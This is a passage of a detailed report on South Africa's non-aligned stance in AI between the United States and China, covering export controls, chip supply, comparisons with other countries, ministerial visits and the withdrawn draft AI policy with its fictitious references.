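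BIS also warned that it might act against countries that tolerate evasion, including through import restrictions, new chip licences and a lower status in the export control system. Even a willing government can have trouble policing chips. Malaysia's trade minister complained that the country could not enforce the controls unless Washington told it who was importing the chips, according to TechCentral's *Malaysia wants US to name Nvidia chip importers* (2026). South African officials would probably want the same information about importers in their country.

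Congress has considered going further but does not appear to have changed the controls since the rule took effect. The House of Representatives had earlier passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill against remote access, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval to tighten chip controls and were considering doing so in the annual defence bill. If Congress puts controls into law, a later administration will find them harder to drop than the 2025 tiers.

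The November rule may not be final either. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and South African companies could submit one asking how BIS will count linked data centres.

### The queue for chips and the cost of money

A South African buyer that needs no licence still needs Nvidia to sell it the chips. When chips are scarce, the largest American cloud companies have advantages because they order far more and can commit to purchases years ahead.

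American export rules protect the supply of some chips to American buyers. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales to China of certain older but still powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, on conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). Exporters must show that they are not diverting factory capacity from American users, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to users in the United States. The conditions don't protect supply for buyers in South Africa, who may now have to compete with Chinese companies that previously couldn't buy the chips.

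TechCentral warned that South Africa could lose chip allocations and money by staying outside Pax Silica, but there is no public evidence that Nvidia has prioritised a member over an African customer. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to look after Cassava, because it owns shares in the company.

Money is a more immediate problem for Cassava, which is trying to raise up to $1 billion. Chips lose value quickly, so lenders want to know that a data centre will stay busy and be able to replace its chips. A lender may now ask about Chinese customers, because a breach of the November rule could threaten future chip supplies. If political risk added one percentage point to the interest rate on a $1 billion loan, Cassava would pay an extra $10 million a year and have to charge customers more or buy fewer chips.

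Pax Silica's members share investment opportunities, according to the Reuters article that TechCentral carried in August, and South Africa would gain access to them by joining. But private investors can already back South African projects.

### Could the services stop?

Most South Africans use AI through services that run on someone else's servers, and the American government doesn't routinely require licences for this. Wiley says BIS has generally not treated remote use of software on an American server as an export if the user can't download it. The November rule narrows that position for large amounts of computing power, but an office worker in Durban can still ask a chatbot to summarise a contract without anyone applying for a licence. BIS has also removed the controls introduced with the 2025 tiers on the weights of advanced closed models.

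Washington could still stop a service through sanctions. If it blacklisted a South African data-centre company for helping Chinese customers evade the rules, American suppliers might stop providing the company with software updates and support as well as chips. This would be far narrower than cutting off the whole country, which would hurt American companies' customers and investments there.

American and Chinese suppliers are more likely than either government to withdraw a service, for instance because a market is unprofitable or a customer has broken their terms, and South Africa's neutrality does not prevent such decisions.

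### What is China planning to restrict?

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies for export control. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministries propose to ban exports of 14 technologies and let companies export the other 26 only if they follow the rules.

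China's draft export controls are not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported that the draft appeared while China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety. South Africa had no visible part in the drafting or the talks.

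The bans would hardly affect South African users. They cover, for instance, models trained on what China calls its core data and powerful AI agents for Chinese defence or critical infrastructure. The restricted list includes models that a Johannesburg bank might want. A model is restricted if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable, according to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. The abandoned American controls on model weights used the same training threshold.

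What the bank could do would depend on how it got the model:

- It could use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a connection to its own software (an API). The Chinese ministries have left all of these outside the controls.
- It could download a model whose developer had already published it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the size limit, but ranks among the top ten. It escapes the restrictions because DeepSeek has released the weights. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt for the same reason, although both are above the size limit.
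- It could not install an unpublished restricted model on servers in South Africa unless the Chinese developer had permission. ERNIE 5.0, Baidu's closed model, has more than two trillion parameters and would not qualify for the open-source exemption.

Running a strong closed Chinese model in Johannesburg would let a bank keep control of its data, but it would need China's permission. Huawei Cloud could face the same obstacle if it wanted to offer a closed model from its South African data centres.

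Access to future open-weight models is less certain. The exemption covers technology that is already public, which a new model isn't until its developer releases it. AsiaOne reported in October that China planned simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that developers may have to apply before publishing some of their largest models. If so, Beijing could delay or stop a release, but it could not recall models that South Africans had already downloaded.

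In August, Reuters reported that Beijing was weighing limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models. So far it has chosen a milder course. Chinese companies earn money from foreign users, and cutting off Africa would undermine China's own promotion of open models. These reasons for restraint would matter less if officials came to see a particular model as dangerous.

There was no sign of a final list by early December, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The draft, as Chinese officials and media have described it, does not exempt WAICO members. China might approve their applications faster, but it hasn't promised to.

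### Has South Africa been refused anything?

No documented case has come to light of either government refusing or delaying the delivery of advanced chips or AI models to South Africa. Some cases could have stayed private, because BIS keeps licence applications confidential and companies rarely disclose supply problems.

The public evidence is mildly encouraging. On 26 August, about six weeks after South Africa helped found WAICO, van Rooyen reported the plan to install Nvidia's top-end B300s in Centurion. Joining the Chinese-led organisation had evidently not deterred the companies from ordering them. But South Africa's neutrality probably had little to do with this, since Washington does not require a licence for ordinary South African buyers. The announcement is also weaker evidence of access than a delivery would be.

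## How have other countries in the middle fared?

Several countries work with both the United States and China on AI, and most of them can still buy American chips. Washington has drafted a threat against countries that join both coalitions, but it is not known to have punished any country for joining WAICO. It has penalised these countries, mainly through tariffs and chip licence requirements, but for other stated reasons.

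| Country | Memberships | Pressure from Washington | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica and WAICO | A draft letter, apparently unsent | A US licence for 45,000 Nvidia chips |
| India | Pax Silica and BRICS | Tariffs of 50% in 2025, half of them over Russian oil | Very large investments by American cloud companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Pax Silica and BRICS | Slow chip licences and demands to cut Chinese links | Large chip approvals, after major concessions |
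| Indonesia | WAICO and BRICS | A chip licence requirement from November 2026 | Too early to tell |

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the best test of the American threat. It belongs to both coalitions and needs a US licence for advanced chips, so Washington could punish it by leaving an application unanswered.

Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June 2026, and three weeks later the country signed the WAICO agreement. It did not play down the second signature. At the Shanghai conference the next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping, spoke second and opened in Mandarin, according to RUSI, a London think tank.

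Kazakhstan also uses both American and Chinese technology. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and developers built its two best-known Kazakh-language models on weights published by the American company Meta. A third model, AlemLLM, came out of a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI, while Kazakh teachers use OpenAI's products (Alekeyev, 2026, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*).

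Washington's only known response to the double membership is the draft letter that Reuters reported on 14 August. In the version TechCentral carried, an unnamed US official explained the letter's message as "you can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan's government has not commented. Four days after the report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for researchers, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Eurasianet read this and similar projects as a sign that Kazakhstan would not give in. But the academies had probably been negotiating for some time, so the agreement is better evidence that Kazakhstan was continuing existing plans than that it was defying Washington. On 9 November Alekeyev wrote that the letter was still unsent.

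Meanwhile, Kazakhstan's largest AI project has gone ahead. It is a group of data centres at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, and its main developer is Firebird, an American company backed by Nvidia. The order of events is important:

- By 15 June, before Kazakhstan joined either coalition, it had signed accords with Firebird worth up to $10 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird*.
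- By 10 August, after it had joined both, the project had an American export authorisation, according to Birbayeva (2026), in *Kazakhstan Emerges as Firebird AI Market With Data Center Valley Project*.
- In October, Nvidia put the licence at 45,000 of its Grace Blackwell chips, according to ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026). This may well be the same authorisation.
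- In November, Kazakhstan signed preliminary agreements with Firebird and two other companies for a second phase of 480 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *Kazakhstan signs data centre deals with Gaw Capital, Boosteroid, Firebird*.

That one licence covers more chips than Cassava hopes to have in the whole of Africa by 2030. However, Washington may have granted it before Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement, so it doesn't prove that American officials were willing to overlook the second membership. As far as outsiders know, they have left the licence in place. Firebird does not expect to open the first phase commercially until the third quarter of 2027, which gives Washington plenty of time to change its mind.

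Kazakhstan's first supercomputer was late because the country had to wait for an American licence, RUSI noted, but that was in 2024, before either coalition existed.

The United States has good reasons to be patient with Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia. In November 2025 it also joined the Abraham Accords, a set of American-brokered agreements with Israel. Alekeyev thinks Kazakhstan lowers the risk further by giving the United States a platform for promoting its preferred AI rules and giving China a prominent participant in its new institution.

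China isn't known to have objected to Kazakhstan's membership of Pax Silica. So far, Kazakhstan's double membership has led to one threat, which was not sent, and no clear penalty.

### India

India is a founding member of BRICS, but it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026 and the San Francisco Declaration in November. It is not among the known members of WAICO.

India is not a very useful guide for South Africa on staying out of WAICO, because it has its own dispute with China. After a deadly border clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers in 2020, India banned TikTok and hundreds of other Chinese apps and kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. It would probably have been wary of a Chinese-led AI organisation whatever the United States wanted. South Africa has no comparable dispute with China, and its mobile operators depend on Huawei.

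The United States did penalize India for dealing with one of its rivals, but that rival was Russia, not China. In August 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, half of which was punishment for buying Russian oil. In February 2026 the two governments announced a deal to lower the tariffs, and India joined Pax Silica the same month. Joining looks like part of a wider reconciliation, although neither government has described it as a condition of the tariff deal.

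American technology companies promised large investments in India before the reconciliation, while the 50% tariffs were still in force. Google promised $15 billion for an AI hub in the state of Andhra Pradesh in October 2025. Microsoft promised $17.5 billion that December, a few days before Pax Silica began. They presumably wanted access to 1.4 billion potential customers and a large supply of engineers.

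This supports Malatsi's view that investment can continue without membership of an American coalition. But it also shows how much market size matters. Microsoft's Indian pledge was nearly 60 times the roughly $300 million it promised South Africa the same year, though India's population is only about 23 times as large.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example of a country that gave up Chinese ties for American chips. Its leading AI company, G42, had worked closely with Chinese suppliers, and American officials feared that advanced technology would leak to China through it. In late 2023 G42's chief executive said the company could not do much more with its Chinese partners if it wanted to work more closely with American ones. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. In April 2024 Microsoft invested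 $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement negotiated with the American and Emirati governments.

In March 2025 the Emirati government announced plans to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, the two countries agreed to build a huge AI campus there. In return, the UAE promised to fund American data centres at least as large as those it was building at home, and to bring its security rules closer to those of the United States. Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the deal would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

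After the preliminary deal was announced, the Commerce Department took about six months to authorise a large sale of chips to G42 itself. It approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or 7% of the annual figure in the deal. American companies building in the UAE got some of their licences earlier.

The UAE could keep some ties with China. It stayed in BRICS, which it had joined in 2024, and its two mobile operators have long used Huawei equipment. Washington focused on the company that would hold the chips. A South African data-centre company could probably make a similar promise about its own equipment and customers without the government changing its foreign policy.

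American negotiators used wider approvals of Nvidia chips as an inducement in Armenia's peace deal with Azerbaijan, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* (Constantin, 2026). Firebird opened a data centre in Armenia in August. *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the opening mainly to Washington's willingness to license it. Firebird plans to expand to more than 70,000 chips by the end of 2027.

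The Armenian case should interest South Africa because the concession had nothing to do with AI. If South African companies ever needed American licences, leaving WAICO might not be enough, and Washington might also ask for concessions on Iran, Israel or Black economic empowerment.

### Indonesia

Among the larger countries, Indonesia's position is most like South Africa's. It belongs to BRICS, helped to found WAICO, has not joined Pax Silica, and exports nickel, a mineral that both powers want. It also buys from both. Microsoft announced a $1.7 billion investment there in 2024, and Alibaba and Huawei run cloud data centres in the country.

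In July 2025, six months after Indonesia joined BRICS, President Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on any country that sided with the group's "anti-American policies". He never imposed it on the group as a whole, and Indonesia's membership did not prevent a trade deal. Later that month, Trump agreed to cut the tariff he had planned for Indonesian goods from 32% to 19%. In return, Indonesia promised to remove most of its own tariffs on American goods and its restrictions on exporting critical minerals to the United States.

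The new licence requirement for advanced chips is more serious because it actually restricts a WAICO founder. But WAICO is unlikely to be the reason, since the requirement also covers Singapore.

American officials had some reason to worry that chips in Indonesia would serve Chinese users. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought servers containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta. A Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, was going to use them. The arrangement was legal at the time, but it would now exceed the limit for Chinese customers several times over.

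The requirement had been in force for barely two weeks by early December, so its effect on Indonesian chip supplies is still unknown. If licences are slow to arrive, Indosat will probably suffer more than Microsoft, which can use the exemption for American companies.

### Uzbekistan and Kenya

Uzbekistan has joined WAICO and stayed outside Pax Silica, but wants closer AI cooperation with the United States. Ten days after Reuters reported the draft letter, a presidential aide, Bobur Khodjaev, said his country wanted access to both American chips and cheaper Chinese open-source models, according to Eurasianet.

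Malatsi could have said the same, but Washington has spent the past year and a half expanding its economic ties with Central Asia, so Uzbek officials are talking to a government that wants their cooperation. There is no sign yet that Washington has rewarded or punished Uzbekistan for its position.

Kenya has tried to get closer to Washington. The United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024, a status that brings some military and financial privileges. During President William Ruto's state visit that May, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya, including a data centre powered by geothermal energy. Yet as of August, neither Kenya nor any other African country had joined Pax Silica, so Kenya's ties with Washington may have done more to attract companies than to win it a place in the coalition.

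### The case for hedging

Hedging means keeping useful relations with both powers so that losing one would hurt less. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an American consultancy, recommends something similar for Africa. Hamid Maher, who heads its Casablanca office, said the priority was "not to pick a side too early, but to build resilience by design". He was quoted in *Africa needs to Build AI Resilience As US–China Technology Divide Deepens*, a press release about a report from BCG's research institute.

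BCG advises organisations to keep a fallback for anything they can't do without, such as a model or a cloud service. It also advises them to design their systems so that they can replace one layer without rebuilding the rest, and to use suppliers from different countries so that one country's decisions can't stop everything.

This advice comes from BCG, a consultancy that earns money by helping clients design such systems. It is sensible, but following it costs money. Suppose a South African bank would lose R200 million if its only AI supplier cut it off, and a backup that prevented the loss would cost R10 million a year. The backup is worth buying only if the chance of a cut-off is above 5% a year. A large bank may decide that it is, while a small clinic with less to lose may reasonably go without a backup.

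A stronger argument for hedging is that American rules have changed so often that a country could give up a lot for a privilege that soon disappears. If South Africa had dropped its Chinese suppliers in January 2025 to earn a better place in the Biden administration's chip tiers, it would have done so for a system that Washington abandoned four months later.

China makes hedging easier by asking for very little in return. At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects over five years and training programmes for developing countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). He directed the offer at groups such as BRICS, the Arab League and the African Union, so the UAE and India should qualify for some of it without belonging to WAICO. South Africa would have qualified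 as well.

BCG argues for buying from several suppliers, which South African companies already do. That argument does not establish that a government should join a Chinese-led organisation or an American-led one. India mixes its diplomatic partners freely but keeps Chinese companies out of much of its technology. The UAE did almost the opposite of hedging at G42, while its mobile operators kept Huawei as a supplier.

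### The case for commitment

The opposing argument is that powerful countries keep their best technology for partners they trust. A government that sells advanced chips cannot watch every data centre that buys them, so it looks for evidence that the buyer won't pass them on. G42 sold its Chinese investments and replaced working equipment, which was expensive and therefore more convincing than signing a declaration, which costs nothing.

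American officials who share the draft letter's view of double membership may never remove Kazakhstan from Pax Silica. They could instead offer more to the ten countries that signed in San Francisco and let the others' memberships lose value.

Countries that commit to one side also take a risk, because they have less to bargain with once they give up their alternatives. G42 waited many months for its chips after it turned away from China.

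The evidence so far supports the case for commitment more strongly on particular concessions than on general loyalty. Washington has rewarded countries for removing Chinese equipment, investing in the United States and reaching a peace agreement. It has not shown that it will reward a country merely for joining Pax Silica and staying out of WAICO, or that it will punish one for doing otherwise. Officials and companies publicise deals but seldom refusals, so smaller countries may have lost chips or investment without anyone reporting it.

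### How far do these cases apply to South Africa?

South Africa cannot match the UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, a sum more than three times South Africa's annual economic output. South African companies could change their equipment and customers as G42 did, but they would have to pay to replace any Chinese hardware in their AI data centres. Strictly limiting Chinese customers would cost a company like Cassava less.

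Kazakhstan is a closer comparison, since both countries export minerals that Americans need. South Africa looks stronger by share of American supply, providing about half of American platinum imports, compared with Kazakhstan's 28% of reactor uranium. But the Kazakh state owns most of Kazatomprom, the national uranium company, and can include it in a deal. Private companies control most of South Africa's platinum, so its government has less to offer.

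South Africa differs from these countries most in its relations with Washington. Kazakhstan joined the Abraham Accords, while South Africa is pursuing a genocide case against Israel. India's dispute with Washington was over Russian oil, which Indian companies could buy less of, whereas several American demands on South Africa concern its own laws and court cases. A government that Washington likes can ask it to overlook membership of a Chinese-led body. South Africa would be asking for that favour on top of several others, and it doesn't yet have a place in Pax Silica to protect.

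South Africa has one advantage over Kazakhstan and the UAE. Washington can put pressure on those two by delaying a licence application, but it would have to change its rules to do the same to ordinary South African buyers. Indonesia shows that this can happen to a country with no special quarrel with the United States. It also shows a possible cause. A single large data centre rented to a Shanghai company could damage South Africa's standing with American export officials more than anything Malatsi says about neutrality.

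## What has the government done with each side?

South African ministers have sought help from both the Chinese government and American companies, which fits Malatsi's statement that the country is not choosing sides. They have signed little with either. The links with China are a letter of intent with Huawei, a proposed memorandum on AI and membership of WAICO. Contact with the American companies consists of a week of visits, and the government mentions no signed agreement in its accounts of that week. The national AI policy could turn the minister's position into rules for officials who buy technology, but the public has not seen the new draft.

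### China, July 2025 to September 2026

Malatsi led a delegation to Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai in July 2025, a year before he spoke about neutrality. *South Africa, China to collab on AI research and innovation* (Mzekandaba, 2025) reports that the two countries agreed to advance a proposed memorandum of understanding on AI. Such a memorandum records what two governments hope to do together and usually creates no legal duties. This one would cover joint research and the use of AI in areas such as farming and public services. There is no public sign that the governments have signed it.

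Much of the trip was about getting people online. The delegation discussed satellite broadband for rural areas with the China Satellite Network Company and told the Export-Import Bank of China that South Africa urgently needed finance for its broadband network. Malatsi also visited the headquarters of Huawei and the phone maker Honor as part of a campaign to get smart devices to learners and entrepreneurs. His department said it had secured several "exciting partnerships" and would announce them within days.

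A loan or a satellite network would tie South Africa to China more firmly than a memorandum on AI. China's Export-Import Bank often requires borrowers to buy Chinese equipment, and a country can't easily change satellite networks once it has installed thousands of receivers. But Mzekandaba reported only discussions about both.

The delegation also attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China first proposed WAICO. Malatsi's department therefore had a year's notice of the organisation before he had to explain it to journalists.

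In the same year the science department signed its letter of intent with Huawei. According to the South African Government, the letter covers cloud computing, AI, "smart campus" systems, next-generation networks and a scheme to train professionals. The government's description includes no projects, sums or dates, and a letter of intent normally leaves both sides free to withdraw.

Blade Nzimande, the science minister, was in Shanghai in July 2026 when South Africa joined WAICO. He met his Chinese counterpart, Yin Hejun, and they discussed joint laboratories, quantum computing, cybersecurity, astronomy and exchanges of young scientists, SAnews reported. He then toured Huawei's Shanghai campus and spoke of improving digital skills and infrastructure over the next 10 to 15 years. Officials from the State IT Agency, which buys technology for much of the government, were also present. Neither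 meeting appears to have produced a new agreement.

Nzimande returned to Shanghai in September, three weeks after Malatsi's second set of answers to TechCentral. South Africa was Country of Honour at the Pujiang Innovation Forum, a three-day science and technology gathering. At a conference just before it, a Chinese research official, Li Xiuquan, said China could offer developing countries open-source models, exchange programmes and about 30,000 public datasets, according to allAfrica. He also urged those countries to help write the rules for AI instead of passively receiving the technology.

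The honour gave South African scientists some useful publicity. It is weak evidence of alignment, because Li was addressing developing countries in general and anyone can use the models and datasets he described.

### Silicon Valley, November 2026

President Ramaphosa arrived in California on 14 November for a week-long visit. He brought about 300 people from government, business, universities and the technology sector. Malatsi and Nzimande both went.

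In *President Cyril Ramaphosa arrives in Silicon Valley* (2026), the South African Government said it wanted to benefit from AI while protecting its "digital sovereignty" and "policy autonomy". It described a programme of meetings with companies, investors and academics, but did not mention American officials. In China, South African ministers had dealt with a minister and a state bank as well as with companies. The difference probably reflects both the larger role of private companies in American AI and the bad relations between Pretoria and Washington.

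On 18 November Ramaphosa spoke at a conference that South Africa hosted in San Jose. He warned against dependence, saying that Africa had too often exported raw materials and imported expensive finished products, and that AI must not repeat the pattern. "We cannot be content to remain merely consumers of technologies developed by others," he said, according to the published text, *Address by President Cyril Ramaphosa*. This was fairly direct, since he was speaking to the industry that supplies most of South Africa's AI chips and cloud services, but he also asked for investment and partnership.

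Nzimande closed the conference by saying that some countries were restricting access to knowledge, technology and data, and that this was making research more fragmented. He named no country in the remarks reported in SAnews' *Nzimande calls for concrete AI projects following US visit* (2026). Four months earlier, he had promised in Shanghai to help get WAICO running. His presence at both events is some of the best evidence that the government wants to deal with both sides.

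The delegation visited four large companies over the next two days, according to SAnews:

- At Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on 19 November, they discussed AI for small businesses and Google's investment in cloud services.
- At Cisco, on the same day, they took part in a workshop on digital government and cybersecurity.
- At Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, on 20 November, they heard a presentation on AI.
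- At Microsoft, also on 20 November, they discussed training, the company's South African investments and control over data.

Ramaphosa told Microsoft, "We are very focused on data sovereignty," and welcomed the company's recognition that countries want to keep control of their data. SAnews did not report any specific promise from Microsoft, such as letting government customers hold all their encryption keys.

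South African ministers visited both Cisco and Huawei, which compete to sell network equipment, within about four months. A government would do this if it wanted suppliers to bid against each other.

The clearest sum of money to come out of the trip was South African, a planned $5.7 million (about R100 million) fund for technology start-ups, reported in Channel Africa's *SA President concludes US working visit*. ITWeb reported that Andile Ngcaba, a South African technology investor, had offered R25 million of it. The fund is worth less than 1% of what Cassava is trying to raise, mostly for Nvidia chips, so it may help some start-ups but will do little to increase the country's supply of computing power.

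Critics questioned the trip from the start. Tlhabi (2026), in *Beyond photo ops*, argued that a president travelling with eight ministers should explain to the public why they all had to go. She also wanted any deals to protect jobs, data and sovereignty. The government explained its aims only in general terms, such as "insights" and "opportunities", which are hard to check afterwards.

### The 90-day target

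The target changed slightly during the week. Before the conference, Ramaphosa wanted practical AI initiatives within 90 days of the trip, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *Ramaphosa's AI investment pitch in Silicon Valley*. On 18 November, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, described 90 days as the benchmark for moving from discussion to implementation, according to SAnews' *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026). Nzimande wanted projects under way in 45 to 90 days.

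By the end of the visit, Ramaphosa had told the delegation that the country had to have a national AI action plan within 90 days (Mzekandaba, 2026, *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*). The cabinet confirmed on 27 November that the 90 days began with the delegation's return (SAnews, 2026, *Cabinet backs AI drive to boost economic growth and service delivery*), so the plan is due around 20 February 2027. A promise to write a plan is a modest result for a delegation of 300, and *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days* (Whitehead, 2026) called it the main concrete commitment from the visit.

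Ramaphosa set four priorities for the plan: using AI in public services, attracting investment in data centres, building South Africa's own capabilities, and preparing for risks such as cyberattacks and job losses. A small team led by the Presidency will coordinate the work. He said it "must not become a structure that produces reports without results", and he intends to outline the programme in his State of the Nation Address in February.

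None of these priorities is about how to deal with American and Chinese suppliers, though the work on local capabilities could reduce dependence on both. Ramaphosa's goal of exporting computing services to the rest of Africa and beyond could create a new difficulty. In the same week, the United States began to require licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A South African exporter of computing would have to consider that rule when choosing its customers.

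Oosthuizen (2026), in *An open letter to the President*, wanted the government to put clean audits, working wastewater systems and digital identity ahead of its Silicon Valley ambitions. This is a little too strict, since a clinic can use a transcription tool while a city repairs its sewers. But he is right about audits, because a department that can't account for its ordinary spending is unlikely to manage a complicated AI contract well.

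### What has South Africa signed?

| Date | Other party | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Chinese government | Agreement to advance an AI memorandum | No public sign of a signature |
| 2025 | Huawei | Letter of intent on cloud, AI and networks | Signed, but normally not binding |
| July 2026 | China and 27 other countries | WAICO's founding agreement | Signed, but may need Parliament's approval |
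| July 2026 | China's science minister and Huawei | Talks | No known new agreement |
| September 2026 | Organisers of the Pujiang forum | Country of Honour | Ceremonial |
| November 2026 | Google, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft | Visits and workshops | No known signed agreement |
| November 2026 | South African investors | R100 million start-up fund | Announcement |

None of these is a contract to buy AI technology, which would state what the supplier must deliver, at what price, and what happens if it fails. Government bodies do have ordinary contracts with foreign technology companies, but these diplomatic trips are not known to have produced any.

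South Africa's formal ties on AI therefore lean towards China, while its commercial ties lean towards the United States. Ministers have signed documents with Chinese partners, but American companies own much of the cloud infrastructure and supply most of the chips. Judging the country's position from either set of ties alone would be misleading. Ministers have been reasonably even-handed in where they travel and whom they meet, which supports Malatsi's statement. But meetings are easy to hold, and the government has not yet had to give up a supplier or an investment to stay on good terms with both countries.

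### The draft AI policy

Malatsi's department published the 86-page Draft National AI Policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public until 10 June to comment. The draft built on a framework from August 2024, on which the department had received 32 submissions.

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies called the draft a work in progress, with deliberately open-ended language. It also said it wanted a "technology-neutral" approach. Four months later, Malatsi applied the language of neutrality to Washington and Beijing, although the department's principle has nothing to do with which countries suppliers come from.

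According to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the draft would have required organisations to make their AI systems auditable, explain important decisions and keep humans in charge of them. It proposed new bodies, including a national AI commission, a regulator and an ombudsperson, and an insurance "superfund" to compensate people when it was unclear who was liable for harm. DLA Piper found little guidance on how the government would support South African models, computing power or infrastructure. The department had noticed the country's dependence on American and Chinese hardware, but the draft dealt much more with regulating AI than with buying it.

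Stafford Masie, a technology investor, made a blunter version of this complaint in an open letter to Malatsi that TechCentral published on 16 April. He counted seven new institutions in the draft and no public money committed to computing. He also thought the draft neglected open-weight models. Masie wanted the government to subsidise organisations that run such models in South Africa, so that they would rely less on paying foreign companies for each request. He invests in energy infrastructure for data centres, so he could benefit from more local computing. His proposal would still help by making it easier to change models, though most of the subsidised computers would contain Nvidia chips.

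The government withdrew the draft ten days later, after News24, a South African news site, discovered that several of the academic journals it cited did not exist. At least six of the 67 references were fictitious. DLA Piper put the share at "at least 10%", which would mean seven or more. The likely explanation is that somebody used an AI model to write part of the draft and nobody checked the references. Language models sometimes invent convincing sources, an error called hallucination.

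Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility, SAnews reported. The department suspended two officials while it investigated. Its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, called the incident "highly regrettable", according to *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). In September Malatsi gave a fuller explanation, quoted in the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

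Malatsi was less convincing about the rest of the draft. He told MPs in May that much of its substance "had not been widely contested" before the false references came to light (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*). But the public had had only 16 days to read the draft by then, and Masie had already contested a good deal of it on grounds that correct references would not have addressed.

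### The redraft

The department appointed a panel of seven experts in May. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs it. The other members include the AI researcher Vukosi Marivate, a cybersecurity specialist and two lawyers.

The panel advises the officials who write the policy. Its members assess the old draft's positions and evidence, recommend changes, and suggest real sources to replace the invented ones. They will also give a final opinion on whether the new text reflects their advice. The list of tasks that Mzekandaba published does not mention foreign suppliers, but Malatsi can ask the panel for a written opinion on any specific question, so he could ask how the policy should apply his position on the United States and China. There is no public sign that he has.

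The timetable for the new draft has slipped. In May the department planned to send it to the cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. In September Malatsi said it would be ready by March (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). Van Rooyen reported that by late October the policy team was working towards a deadline of 30 November, with the draft due at the cabinet by March 2027 and public comment only after that.

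By 5 December, nobody had publicly confirmed that the team had met its deadline. Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the government will keep the text private until the cabinet approves it for comment. Until then, nobody outside government can check whether the team met the deadline or whether the new version deals with dependence on foreign suppliers.

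In November, the department still aimed to finish the policy in the 2026/27 financial year, which ends on 31 March. That now looks impossible, because if the cabinet approved the draft on 1 March and the public had 60 days to comment, as planned last time, the comment period alone would run until the end of April.

The action plan should therefore appear before the policy. Mzekandaba noted that it was unclear how the two would fit together. Ntshavheni said in San Jose that the government was still discussing whether it needed guidelines or a policy framework, although Malatsi's department had by then spent half a year rewriting a policy. According to TechCentral, the government will provide guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. This could work well for questions that differ between hospitals and banks, but it would handle dependence on foreign suppliers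 poorly, since many sectors rely on the same few companies.

### What would make non-alignment work in practice?

A government that decides case by case needs to be free to decide differently next time. If a department can't leave its supplier, its next decision has already been made for it, whatever the minister says about taking sides. A policy could protect that freedom in four main ways:

| Measure | What it would require | Does South Africa have it? |
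|---|---|---|
| Procurement rules | Bidders disclose their foreign dependencies and the cost of leaving | No known rule of this kind for AI |
| Portability | Suppliers return data in standard formats and help customers move | No known general duty |
| Data-location terms | Sensitive data stays in the country, under the customer's control | Partly |
| Fallback plans | Essential services keep and test an alternative | No known general rule for AI |

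Procurement rules matter most because they apply before the government signs a contract. South Africa's constitution requires public bodies to buy fairly, competitively and cost-effectively. That favours open bidding between American and Chinese companies, but it doesn't specify how officials should weigh a lower price against the difficulty of switching to another system later.

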